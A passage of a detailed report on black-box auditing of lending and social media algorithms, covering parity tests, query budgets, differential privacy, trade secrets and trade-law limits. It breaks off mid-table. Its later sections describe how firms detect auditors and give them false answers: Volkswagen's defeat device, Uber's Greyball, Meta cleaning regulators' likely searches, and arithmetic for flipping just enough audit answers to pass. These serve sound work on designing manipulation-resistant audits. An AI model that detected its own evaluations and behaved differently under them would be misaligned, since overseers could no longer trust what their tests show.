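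Yan and Zhang avoid this problem by assuming that the auditor already knows the population of applicants. Ajarra and Basu avoid it by assuming that the auditor has a pool of realistic inputs whose answers it has not yet seen. For the lender, this pool could be last year's applications with the names and decisions removed. The watchdog could draw its test applicants from the pool, swap their postcodes, and throw out any pair in which the altered application no longer resembles a real one.

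### Comparing two social media feeds

Feeds are harder to compare than a lender's scores and decisions, because two lists of posts may differ a good deal even when the platform treats both users alike. Cen and Shah devised a test of whether two feeds differ too much. It applies to any rule that the algorithm should behave similarly for certain pairs of inputs. One of their examples is a rule that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether the user leans left or right.

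1. The auditor picks two inputs, *x* and *x′*, that describe hypothetical users who differ only in their politics.
2. The platform's algorithm produces a feed of *m* posts for each. A set of numbers describes each post, for example its topic and political slant.
3. The auditor treats each feed as *m* random draws from a probability distribution with *r* unknown parameters, such as an average slant, and estimates the parameters from the posts. Call the two estimates *θ* and *θ′*.
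4. The auditor calculates the distance *D* = (*θ* − *θ′*)ᵀ *I(θ)* (*θ* − *θ′*). The matrix *I(θ)*, called the Fisher information, is large when a feed reveals its parameters precisely, so a clear difference counts for more than a blurred one.
5. The pair fails if *D* ≥ (2/*m*) × *χ²ᵣ*(1 − *ε*). The last term comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such distances get by chance. The auditor chooses *ε*, the false-positive rate.

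If both feeds come from the same distribution and are long enough, the pair fails with probability at most *ε*. The auditor then repeats the procedure with other pairs. It can fail the platform if any pair fails, or only if more than a certain share do.

In the simplest case, one number, such as slant, describes each post, and the auditor already knows how much it varies within a feed. With 30 posts and *ε* at 5%, the threshold is (2/30) × 3.84 = 0.256. The pair fails if the average slants differ by more than the square root of that, or about half a standard deviation, so a large difference can still pass. If the auditor pooled a year of daily feeds, or 10,950 posts per user, it could detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations.

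Cen and Shah use this method because it needs no data about real people. A feed can influence a user's decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, only through the posts in it. So if the best available test cannot distinguish two feeds, nobody could distinguish them by users' later decisions. Cen and Shah compare the test to a "most gullible user", who believes whatever the feed suggests. The argument covers only the posts the auditor tested, though, and a slant too slight to detect in one day's feed may still affect someone who reads it all year.

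Cen and Shah justify the procedure with proofs and ran no experiments. The proofs assume that the posts in a feed are independent draws, whereas a real ranking system might avoid showing two similar posts in a row. Cen and Shah also show that a platform can pass more easily by making its feeds more varied, and they welcome this as an incentive to show people more viewpoints. But in the example above, doubling the spread of slants also doubles the difference in averages that the test allows, which a regulator concerned about medical advice might not welcome.

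Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, changed the test to compare a user's feed with a baseline feed instead of another user's feed. The baseline is what the same user would see without the platform's filtering. On Twitter, it could be the posts of accounts the user follows, newest first. Cen, Mądry and Shah chose this baseline partly because US free-speech law makes it hard for the government to say which content is acceptable.

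The auditor gets both feeds for an invented user and shuffles them so it does not know which is which. It then estimates the parameters of each and calculates the distance between them twice, once with each feed's Fisher information. The platform fails if either distance exceeds the threshold for any of the *n* users tested.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of users tested. At a false-positive rate of 5% per user, a compliant platform tested on 100 users would almost certainly fail for at least one. Cen and colleagues therefore cap the rate at 1/*n*, which is 1% for 100 users. If the 100 results are independent, a compliant platform tested at that rate still has a 63% chance of failing for at least one user, which is too high to support a penalty. To keep the overall risk near 5%, the auditor would have to set the rate at 0.05% per user.

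Cen and colleagues tried the test on simulated feeds of 30 posts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each post was a single number, and the baseline numbers had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The researchers varied the average and variance of the filtered feed and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. Feeds failed more often the further they moved from the baseline, though a feed with a shifted average passed more often if its variance was slightly larger. The simulations show that the arithmetic works as intended, but they don't test whether the method works on real posts, where someone first has to turn text and video into numbers.

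The baseline also limits what the test can find. If a user follows conspiracy theorists, the baseline feed will contain conspiracy theories, and a filtered feed may contain them too and still pass. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the test alongside other rules.

### Choosing each query from the last answer

The watchdog described so far draws up its whole audit set in advance. Yan and Zhang studied auditors who choose each query after seeing the previous answers, which can save many queries if the system is simple.

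Suppose the lender's score is a weighted sum of ten inputs. The system refuses an applicant who earns 20,000 and approves the same applicant at 40,000. The watchdog tries 30,000, then 25,000 or 35,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten queries, it knows the cutoff income to within about 20. It does the same for the other inputs, which brings the total to roughly a hundred queries. It then knows the formula's relative weights and can calculate the parity gap for any population.

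Yan and Zhang study weighted sums of this kind when the inputs in each group follow a normal distribution. They prove that the number of queries grows roughly as the smaller of *d*, the number of inputs, and 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error the auditor accepts in the gap. Random sampling always needs about 1/*ε*² queries, which is 2,500 for an error of two percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. Adaptive querying therefore helps most when the formula has few inputs and the auditor needs a precise estimate. It also comes close to copying the lender's formula, which is one reason lenders want limits on queries.

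Later methods try to measure the gap between how a system treats one group and how it treats another, without reconstructing the model. Ajarra and Basu's *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024), for example, splits the decision rule into simple mathematical components and looks for the important ones that involve the protected attribute. It also identifies the kinds of applicant for whom the gap is largest.

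Yan and Zhang also set a harder goal. They wanted an estimate that would still hold if the company later switched to a different model that gave the same answers to the audited queries. For flexible models this is close to hopeless, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, found. If a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the answers the watchdog has seen place no limits on the rest. The range of gaps that the new model could have is then

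2 − (share of group 1 queried) − (share of group 2 queried)

on a scale from −1 to 1. If the watchdog has tried 5% of the possible applicants in each group, the range is 1.9, and no clever choice of queries can make it smaller than a random sample would.

Godinot and colleagues checked how far this applies to ordinary models by testing 500 configurations of four common types on three datasets, with an audit set a tenth the size of each dataset. On income records for 22,268 adults, linear models left little room for change, while the most flexible models, built from decision trees, left a range of almost 2. The lender's watchdog can still measure the gap in today's model well by random sampling. But if that model is flexible, a good result today is almost no evidence about the next model, so the watchdog has to test that one too.

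### Testing a system that changes

Black-box tests are easy to repeat because they do not depend on how the system works inside. In each new round, the watchdog should resend some of its old applications and also send new ones. If a system that normally gives consistent answers now gives different answers to the old applications, the lender has changed something. New applications are better for measuring the current gap, because the lender has seen the old ones and could have adjusted its system to them.

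Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Cen and Alur warn that running separate tests, even if each is valid, does not control the overall error rate. If the watchdog tests a compliant lender every month at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. It could use a stricter level of 0.42% for each monthly test, but would need about 17,200 queries per group instead of 9,800 to find the same two-point gap.

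Keeping the 5% level and running a second test on new applicants whenever the first is failed is usually more efficient. A compliant lender would fail both tests in the same month at most once in 400 months on average, which lowers the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 3%. A lender with a two-point gap would fail both only 64% of the time in any given month, but that is good enough for detecting a gap that lasts several months.

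### What the interface has to supply

These tests determine most of what an audit interface must be able to do.

| Requirement | For the lender | For a social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Input fields | Every field that the live system uses, each of which the watchdog can set | Age, location, accounts followed, viewing history and the posts available to show |
| Output fields | Score, decision, pass mark and the result of each stage | The posts in order, with their content and a label on advertisements and suggestions |
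| Material for comparison | A pool of real applications without names or decisions | The baseline feed for the same user |
| Query volume | About 20,000 a month, and 40,000 in a month with a second test | For 100 pairs of users with ten 30-post feeds each, 2,000 feeds |
| Version label | On every answer, covering the model, the pass mark and any filters | On every answer, covering the ranking model and any experiment that the user is in |
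| Logs | Time, input, output and version of every query, plus the number of real decisions made under each version | The same, plus the posts that were available at the time |

The number of queries is modest, since at one a second the lender's system could answer 40,000 applications in just over eleven hours. According to Godinot and colleagues, auditors in practice agree a query budget with the platform beforehand. The watchdog should therefore work out its sample sizes before it negotiates, and ask for enough queries to cover second tests and small groups.

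The score matters as well as the decision. If an applicant scores 590 with one postcode and 540 with the other, and the lender refuses both applications, a watchdog that sees only decisions will record no difference.

If the lender installs a new model halfway through a test, the result is an average of the two models and describes neither. Version labels let the watchdog separate the two halves or start again. The watchdog can also use the count of real decisions under each version to see how many people each model affected, which it needs to know if the older one turns out to have broken the law.

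The lender also has to keep invented applicants out of its training data and credit files, so it must mark them somewhere. It should add the mark only after the system has scored them, because a system that can detect invented applicants could be made to score them differently from real ones.

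## How user data and trade secrets are protected

An interface of this size would give the watchdog up to 40,000 of the lender's scores a month and a pool of last year's applications. The applications could expose applicants' finances, and the scores could let someone rebuild the lender's model without seeing its code.

Tests that use invented loan applicants or social media users pose little privacy risk. Cen and colleagues also allow inputs made from real users' features, once the platform has processed them to protect privacy. But a watchdog checking how a lender treated actual applicants needs records about them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly warns in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that testing a system for discriminatory loan recommendations might require personal data about applicants.

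### Removing or replacing personal data

Data minimisation means handing over only the data that a stated purpose requires. It is a principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. To compare decisions in two districts, the watchdog needs each applicant's district and the decision they received, but no names. Removing names from more detailed records gives weak protection. If only one 61-year-old self-employed vet applied from a district last year, anyone who knows the vet can find their row and see their debts.

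Data minimisation can also limit what the watchdog can test. A lender can answer a request by supplying only applicants' districts and its decisions, but the watchdog then can't check whether income explains a gap in approval rates between districts.

Synthetic data is meant to let the watchdog analyse a full table as it likes without seeing real people's records. A program learns the statistical patterns in the real applications and generates artificial applicants with similar patterns. However, it may leave out unusual applicants, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

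### Differential privacy

Totals can leak personal data too. Suppose the watchdog asks how many applicants from one district the lender refused, and the answer is 2,300. It then asks for the same total without 61-year-old vets and gets 2,299, so it now knows that the vet didn't get the loan.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough random noise to each answer to hide whether any one person is in the data. Take two databases, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

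Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

whichever of the two databases has the extra person. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0.5, no answer is more than about 1.65 times as likely with the vet's record as without it. At 0.05, the factor is 1.05.

For a count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 2.8 people at *ε* = 0.5. The watchdog might receive 2,303 and 2,298 in reply to its two questions, and it could learn almost nothing about the vet from the difference.

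The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts a small group's percentage much more than a large group's. If *n* people applied from each district, and the watchdog already knows *n*, the noise adds a typical error of 2/(*εn*) to the parity gap. Suppose the true gap is two percentage points and about half of all applicants get a loan.

| Applicants per district | *ε* | Typical error from noise | Typical error from sampling |
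|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 points | 1 point |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 points | 5 points |
| 200 | 0.05 | 20 points | 5 points |

Noise at *ε* = 0.5 hardly affects the results when each district has 5,000 applicants. If each has only 200, the stronger setting would hide even a large gap, though a sample that small is too small to detect a two-point gap even without noise.

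The values of *ε* add up when the watchdog asks several questions about the same people. Ten questions at 0.5 give a total of 5, at which a set of answers can be 148 times as likely with someone's record as without it. A lender that allows a total of 0.5 would have to answer each of the ten questions at 0.05, which moves the watchdog from the first row of the table to the second. Someone therefore has to set the total and decide when it resets, for example with each month's new applicants.

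### How these restrictions change an audit's findings

In *Access Denied*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to measure how much each kind of protection distorts audit results. They trained one model on records of people released on parole in the US state of Georgia (25,835 people) to predict who would reoffend within three years, and another on records of people on low incomes in New York (221,702 people) to predict who had public health insurance. They used 70% of each dataset for training and the other 30% to audit the model for racial gaps, repeating this with 100 random splits. They then degraded the audit data and counted how many of the resulting estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the original audit.

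Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To test large gaps too, the researchers made a second version of each case by reassigning people's race so that 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

Noisy totals did best, giving generally reliable estimates even at *ε* = 0.05 when the data covered more than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, *ε* had to be about 0.5. Totals can also provide evidence in a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of counts when it examined the tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

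Smaller samples of individual records were less reliable. When the researchers removed 70% of the records, the share of estimates inside the original interval fell from 100% to 68% on average. When the parole model disadvantaged Black people by seven points, more than a tenth of the 1,000-person samples and a quarter of the 500-person samples suggested that it disadvantaged white people instead.

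Removing fields made the audits less reliable when the auditor had to run the reduced records back through the model. The insurance audit became unreliable after losing just two or three of the least important inputs, and the parole audit after losing five to seven. Where the true gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. (Zaccour and colleagues also write that the estimates remain reliable after most inputs are removed, which is hard to reconcile with these results.) A lender can avoid the problem by running its system on the complete applications and deleting fields afterwards, so that the file contains the decisions based on complete data.

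Synthetic data did worst. Of the four generators tested, PrivBayes made every model look fair regardless of the real gap, and the other three captured part of it. In the large-gap cases, almost no estimate fell inside the original interval. Those cases may be unusually hard because the race labels in them followed the model's own predictions, and a generator might reproduce a simple link between postcode and ethnicity more accurately. But even with the original race labels, at most 8% of the reported estimates fell inside the interval.

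The interval is a strict standard, since an estimate can fall outside it and still support the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues consider a wrong conclusion highly unlikely if the data is complete and the sample is reasonable. In their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), they argue that incomplete data tends to hide disparities, so a watchdog should take seriously any disparity it finds in such data. In their experiments, however, a model with little or no gap looked biased when they deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records.

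### Privacy-protected scores for job adverts

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed an audit interface for social media with differential privacy built in. It gives access to the relevance estimator, the software that predicts how likely a user is to engage with a post or advert. Platforms use these predictions to order feeds and, together with advertisers' bids, to choose adverts. The raw scores are sensitive because they can reveal personal details. A user with a high score for disability insurance adverts, for example, may well be disabled or care for someone who is.

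An audit has four steps.

1. The auditor picks an advert and recruits people whose gender and qualifications it knows. It uploads the advert with one list of men and one of women.
2. The platform calculates how relevant the advert is to each person, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group got each score, adds Laplace noise to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
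4. The auditor compares the two groups, looking only at people who are qualified for the job.

The same three researchers had already studied this problem from outside, in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They ran real job adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn and measured who saw them. They found a gender skew on Facebook that differences in qualifications could not explain. To rule out qualifications, they needed to know the gender balance among the current staff of several employers, and this method doesn't work for housing adverts or for race.

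With the interface, they could have tested directly whether Facebook's software scored qualified women lower than qualified men. Rival advertisers' bids and how long men and women spend online would not have affected the result. The scores alone would not have shown who saw an advert, because bids and budgets affect that too.

Imana and colleagues worked out the price of privacy in extra volunteers. Let *α* be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, *δ* the chance of error it accepts, |*A*| the number of groups and |*Y*| the number of possible scores. Without noise, each group needs at least

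(2/*α*²) × ln(2|*A*||*Y*|/*δ*)

qualified people. With noise, provided that *ε* is greater than *α*/2, it needs

(8/*α*²) × ln(3|*A*||*Y*|/*δ*).

For two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerated gap of 20 points and 95% confidence, adding noise raises the requirement from 450 people per group to 1,879. The proof overstates the effect of weak noise, because it reserves half of the permitted error for noise however little there is. At *ε* = 0.5, dividing the error better would lower the requirement to about 830. The bigger obstacle is testing for a smaller gap, since a gap of two points requires about 188,000 people per group with noise, far more than an auditor could recruit.

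The design also protects users better from the auditor than from the platform. Imana and colleagues point out that the platform does not need to collect anyone's race or gender, but it could probably guess what distinguishes two separate lists of names. They analysed the design mathematically and left building it with a platform to future work.

### What the EU's data protection guidelines add

In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the draft version, as summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), a company that processes personal data because of the Digital Services Act (DSA) still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and must process only the minimum necessary.

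The guidelines do not settle how this applies to audits. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges complaints that the guidelines omit Article 40, the act's provision on data access, and promises to address it separately.

Two of the board's other positions affect what a watchdog would find in a platform's records. A platform should not keep collecting data to profile a user while that user has chosen a feed without profiling. It also should not permanently store an age or age range that it estimated to protect minors, unless it has another legal basis. A watchdog studying a platform's treatment of 16-year-olds through its records may therefore find that the platform kept no record of who was 16. It would then have to use test accounts, or volunteers who state their age.

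### How a model can be copied through queries

An interface can reveal a company's model even if it exposes no personal data. The halving method described earlier recovers a weighted sum of ten inputs from decisions alone in about a hundred queries. If the interface also returns scores, eleven queries are enough. The tester submits one application and then ten more, each with a different input changed. If an extra 1,000 of income adds four points, the weight on income is four points per 1,000.

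A model built from hundreds of decision trees has no formula that short. Someone copying it would send thousands of varied applications and train a new model on the answers. The copy would be imperfect, but it could still help a rival that lacks years of repayment records, or a fraudster looking for false details that get a loan approved.

The watchdog's log of queries contains everything needed to make a copy of the model. The watchdog has no use for a copy, but a hacker could steal the log, or an official could take it to a new job with a competitor.

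Lenders can respond by limiting the number of queries. This makes a complex model harder to copy, because a copy trained on 500 answers will usually be worse than one trained on 40,000, but it does very little to protect a simple model. A cap of 1,000 queries would be enough to copy the weighted sum 90 times, but too low for the paired test to detect a two-point gap, which takes about 1,560 queries.

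Giving less detail in each answer also slows copying, but it hides evidence. For example, if the interface gave scores only in bands of 100 points, the watchdog would miss a fall from 590 to 540.

A better restriction for the paired test is to return only totals, because the watchdog needs the number of applicants whose decision changed in each direction, but not each applicant's score. The interface would have to refuse very small batches or add noise, since a batch of one pair would reveal an individual answer. But the lender would do the counting, so the watchdog would have to trust the lender's totals.

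### Secure rooms, confidentiality and staged disclosure

Other safeguards control who handles the answers and where, and can leave the test unchanged. In a secure room, which may be a remote computer system, an analyst works with complete records but can take away only results that someone has checked. Pasquale's reading rooms of 2010 used the same idea. Zaccour and colleagues describe a newer version that researchers used to evaluate recommendation systems, in which the companies ran the auditors' analyses and returned totals with differential privacy. That version depends on the company cooperating and on the auditors having enough freedom in what they ask. A lender that runs the room can watch the investigation unfold, but if the watchdog runs it, the records have to leave the lender.

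Confidentiality duties are cheaper and don't make the test less accurate, but they can only deter leaks, not prevent them, and they deter only if someone can trace a leak to its source. NTIA therefore recommends vetting researchers beforehand and monitoring what they do. One response to its consultation proposed an interface with several levels of access, based on how much the company trusts the user.

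In a related case, European regulators had to decide how far to rely on such duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising it. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, although it called the click data highly unique. In the letter itself, Talus (2026), the board's chair, warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. A lender therefore could not assume that its records were anonymous just because it had copied the Google arrangement.

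Staged disclosure gives different information to different audiences. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes, for example, that companies publish their systems' error rates but show the code only to regulators. A company may claim secrecy to protect an invention or to hide a bad system, and outsiders can't tell which, so the paper argues that regulators should treat the claim as open to challenge. If a system is less accurate for one group, or makes one type of error much more often than the other, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify the secrecy.

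This approach suits systems whose mistakes eventually become known. The lender can publish how many of its borrowers default in each district, but not how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the complaints are about those refusals. For a lender, the trigger for further disclosure would have to include other evidence, such as approval rates or the results of the watchdog's paired test.

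### Source code and trade agreements

Showing code to regulators can also conflict with trade law. Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of foreign-owned software as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, extends this ban to algorithms expressed in source code. But Article 19.16 lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over the code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement between the EU and the UK leaves courts, tribunals and competition authorities free to demand code, but other regulators have to rely on its more general exceptions.

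The CPTPP, the main trans-Pacific agreement, has no similar exception for regulators in its source-code article, but the article's ban covers only mass-market software. It probably doesn't cover a scoring system that a lender wrote for its own use, though it might cover an app that millions of people install.

The United States did the most to promote these clauses, but its support has weakened. In October 2023 it withdrew its backing for a source-code rule in digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate.

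An audit interface mostly avoids the problem, because the watchdog can query the algorithm without seeing its code. If the results look suspicious, a request for the code behind them would fit the North American exception well. A permanent feed of a platform's live code would be harder to defend as part of a "specific" investigation. The exception covers only regulators and courts, so a government could not use it to make a foreign company show its code to university researchers or journalists.

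## How a platform can give the watchdog false answers

A lender that runs an audit interface knows which applications come from the watchdog. They arrive through a separate channel under the watchdog's own access key, thousands at a time, in pairs that differ only in postcode. The lender also has to mark them to keep them out of its credit files. It could easily add a rule that approves more of the watchdog's applicants from the complaining districts than it would if they were real. Giving a tester different answers from those ordinary users receive is audit manipulation, and a dedicated interface makes it easier.

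A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. Suppose the interface approves an invented applicant, and the next day the lender refuses a real person with the same details. The lender may have lied to the watchdog, its engineers may have connected the interface to an old copy of the model by mistake, or it may have raised its pass mark overnight for everyone. Testing an old copy by mistake can make the watchdog's measurement as wrong as a lie would. If the pass mark changed, the measurement was correct at the time but is now out of date. To punish the lender for deception, the watchdog would usually need evidence of what the lender's staff knew and intended.

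### Volkswagen, Uber and Meta

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

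The software used the car's sensors to detect whether a test was under way. In its notice of violation, sent to the company in September 2015, EPA listed the inputs as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel.

In 2014 a team at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on the road. The cars polluted far more there than in the laboratory, but the team could not tell why from the measurements. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the results raised the questions that led regulators to the software. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions,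 and recalled cars for an update that made little difference. It admitted the deception only after the regulators refused to approve its next models without a proper explanation.

Even then, EPA did not know how far the cheating went. In November 2015 it accused Volkswagen of fitting a similar device to larger diesels from model years 2014 to 2016. Less than three weeks later, company officials told EPA that every diesel of that size sold in the United States since 2009 had one. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

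The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that the ride-hailing company Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them false information. In 2014 Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and inspectors there posed as customers to collect evidence. If Uber had tagged an inspector's account, the app showed cars that did not exist, or none at all. To find officials, Uber's staff watched for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app near government offices, and checked whether a customer's payment card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Uber defended Greyball as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including some who meant to harm drivers, but within days the company banned using the tool against regulators.

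Greyball suggests that test accounts may not protect a watchdog from manipulation. A platform may still recognize an official posing as a customer by their work phone, work payment card or office address.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could give officials false answers by guessing what they would type into a search box, without having to identify anyone. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about fraudulent adverts on both services, many of them for fake investments or with invented celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

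Japanese regulators were checking Meta's progress against scam adverts in its Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the adverts on its platforms. In December 2025, Reuters used internal Meta documents to report how the company had responded, in an article that appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to look for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. One stated aim was to make such adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". According to a later memo, staff had found fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent member of the ruling party praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rules that Meta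 had feared.

Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. According to the copy of the article in Carrier Management (2025), the company built a list of keywords for each country that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Managers also proposed removing the keyword search, but Meta decided against it because regulators might object.

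Meta replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted adverts disappeared from its platforms as well as from the library. It also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The first point is fair, since the library does not seem to have hidden any advert that was still running. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the advertising in Japan, and Meta cleaned that sample more thoroughly than the rest. A lender would be doing the same if it corrected its decisions only for people who resembled the watchdog's test applicants. The fall in users' reports is better evidence of a real improvement because it does not depend on the choice of keywords, although Meta counted the reports itself.

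In December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam adverts (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

### Data that is wrong without a proven lie

Researchers who study platforms have encountered faulty data more often than proven deception. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions three such cases, all involving access that a platform had agreed to give.

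Social Science One was a partnership through which Facebook gave academics data on how its users shared and read web links. The data arrived after repeated delays. The Washington Post reported in September 2021 that Facebook had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not determine, although it had told researchers that everyone was included. An Italian academic noticed the problem by comparing the data with Facebook's own published report. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then researchers had used the data in published work, and any finding about the average American user was about people with an interest in politics.

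A lender could make the same kind of mistake. Its fraud filter might reject some applications before scoring, while the program that exports last year's decisions collects only those with a score. If the filter rejects more people from the complaining districts, their refusals are missing from the file, and the parity gap looks smaller than it was. This could happen without anyone at the lender intending it, but a company has little reason to search for mistakes that make it look better.

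In the second case, the data may have been sound, but Facebook's algorithm changed during the study. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta on experiments with consenting users. In one, some users saw posts in order of time for three months while a comparison group kept the standard algorithm, and the two groups ended up about equally polarised. But during those months Meta was also using emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election, and these altered the standard algorithm. The comparison group therefore saw an unusual version of Facebook, possibly with less misinformation than usual. The experiment shows what happened under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm in an ordinary year.

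Meta had an obvious reason for the emergency measures, unrelated to the study. Platforms routinely make such changes, and they mislead a tester mainly when nobody records them. If every post had carried a version label, the researchers could have compared the weeks before and after each change.

Since 2023, TikTok has offered researchers an API that returns details of public videos. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) judged TikTok the most restrictive of the four social media companies they examined closely. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested the API on videos that volunteers had been shown. It returned nothing for about one video in eight, for no apparent reason, and the missing videos included adverts and some of TikTok's own videos. A watchdog that used this API to count the adverts shown to minors could undercount them, and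 would not be able to tell unless it also had volunteers or test accounts.

An outsider can hardly tell whether such gaps are careless or deliberate. Volkswagen, for example, described its emissions as a technical problem for more than a year.

### How few answers need to change

Falsifying a test might seem to be a large job, but the arithmetic favours the cheat. A platform that wants to pass has to move the parity gap only as far as the legal limit. Godinot and colleagues worked out in 2026 how many answers this takes. Let *d* be the true gap in the audit set, *η* the largest gap that the law tolerates, and *n*ₘᵢₙ the number of people in the smaller of the two groups. The platform then has to flip at least

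*m* = (|*d*| − *η*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up to a whole number.

If a group has *n* members, changing one member's answer from refusal to approval raises the group's approval rate by 1/*n*. A flip affects only one group and has the most effect in the smaller one, so it can narrow the gap by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ. Dividing the excess gap by that figure gives the formula. In an audit set of 400 people split equally between two groups, each false answer changes one group's rate by half a percentage point, so two are enough to hide one percentage point.

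In the test of the lender, each group has 5,000 applications. The true gap is eight points and the legal limit is five, so the lender has to hide three points. This takes 0.03 × 5,000 = 150 false approvals, or 1.5% of the 10,000 answers. If the watchdog reports a breach only when chance cannot explain the excess, about 115 well-chosen false approvals would be enough.

The lender could give false answers without seeing the whole audit set first. The true system refuses 2,300 of the 5,000 applications with a postcode from the complaining districts. If the lender approved every twelfth refused application when the request came from the watchdog, it would add about 190 approvals and reduce the gap to roughly 4.2 points. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines without changing the model.

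Falsifying results for a small group is even easier. The watchdog's 5,000 pairs include 200 self-employed applicants with short credit histories, so the platform can hide a difference of three percentage points among them with six false answers.

Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to three real datasets to calculate how many answers a company would have to change in each to hide half of its gap.

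| Decision and groups compared | True gap | Answers in the audit | Answers to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 6,750 | 38 |
| Reoffending by US defendants, by race | 16.4 points | 1,389 | 39 |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.8 points | 18,225 | 7 |

The figure for hate speech is so low partly because there was less than one point to hide and partly because the smaller language group made up only about 8% of the posts. All these numbers are calculations of what a dishonest company could do, assuming it can override individual answers and tell which group each person belongs to. Both assumptions are realistic for the lender, since the postcode is on the form, but less so for a company that has to guess a person's ethnicity from a name.

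The formula also gives the minimum for only one measure. If the watchdog examines the lender's scores as well as its decisions, or compares the gap across many kinds of applicant, the false answers have to be consistent with each other. If the lender falsely reports that it approved an applicant, it also has to report a false score above 600, and that score should not differ much from those of similar applicants.

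### Misleading samples of true records

A company that supplies records instead of answering queries may be able to mislead the watchdog without falsifying any of them. If the watchdog asks a lender for 2,000 of last year's decisions and lets it choose them, the lender can include more approvals from the districts that complained and more refusals from across the river.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested how far such deception could go before anyone noticed. In their scenario, a company gives a sample to an auditor, and an authority can later compare the sample with the full data. They trained a model on each of seven datasets, most of them drawn from records of the US population, and then played the part of the dishonest company. They measured each model by the ratio behind the four-fifths rule, and all seven fell below the required 0.8.

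The researchers used several methods to produce samples that looked fairer and ran seven statistical tests on each sample to see whether it still resembled the full data. The most successful methods used only real people from the dataset and changed how often each kind of person appeared. The table shows the fairest result that passed all seven tests.

| What the model predicted | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
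|---|---|---|---|
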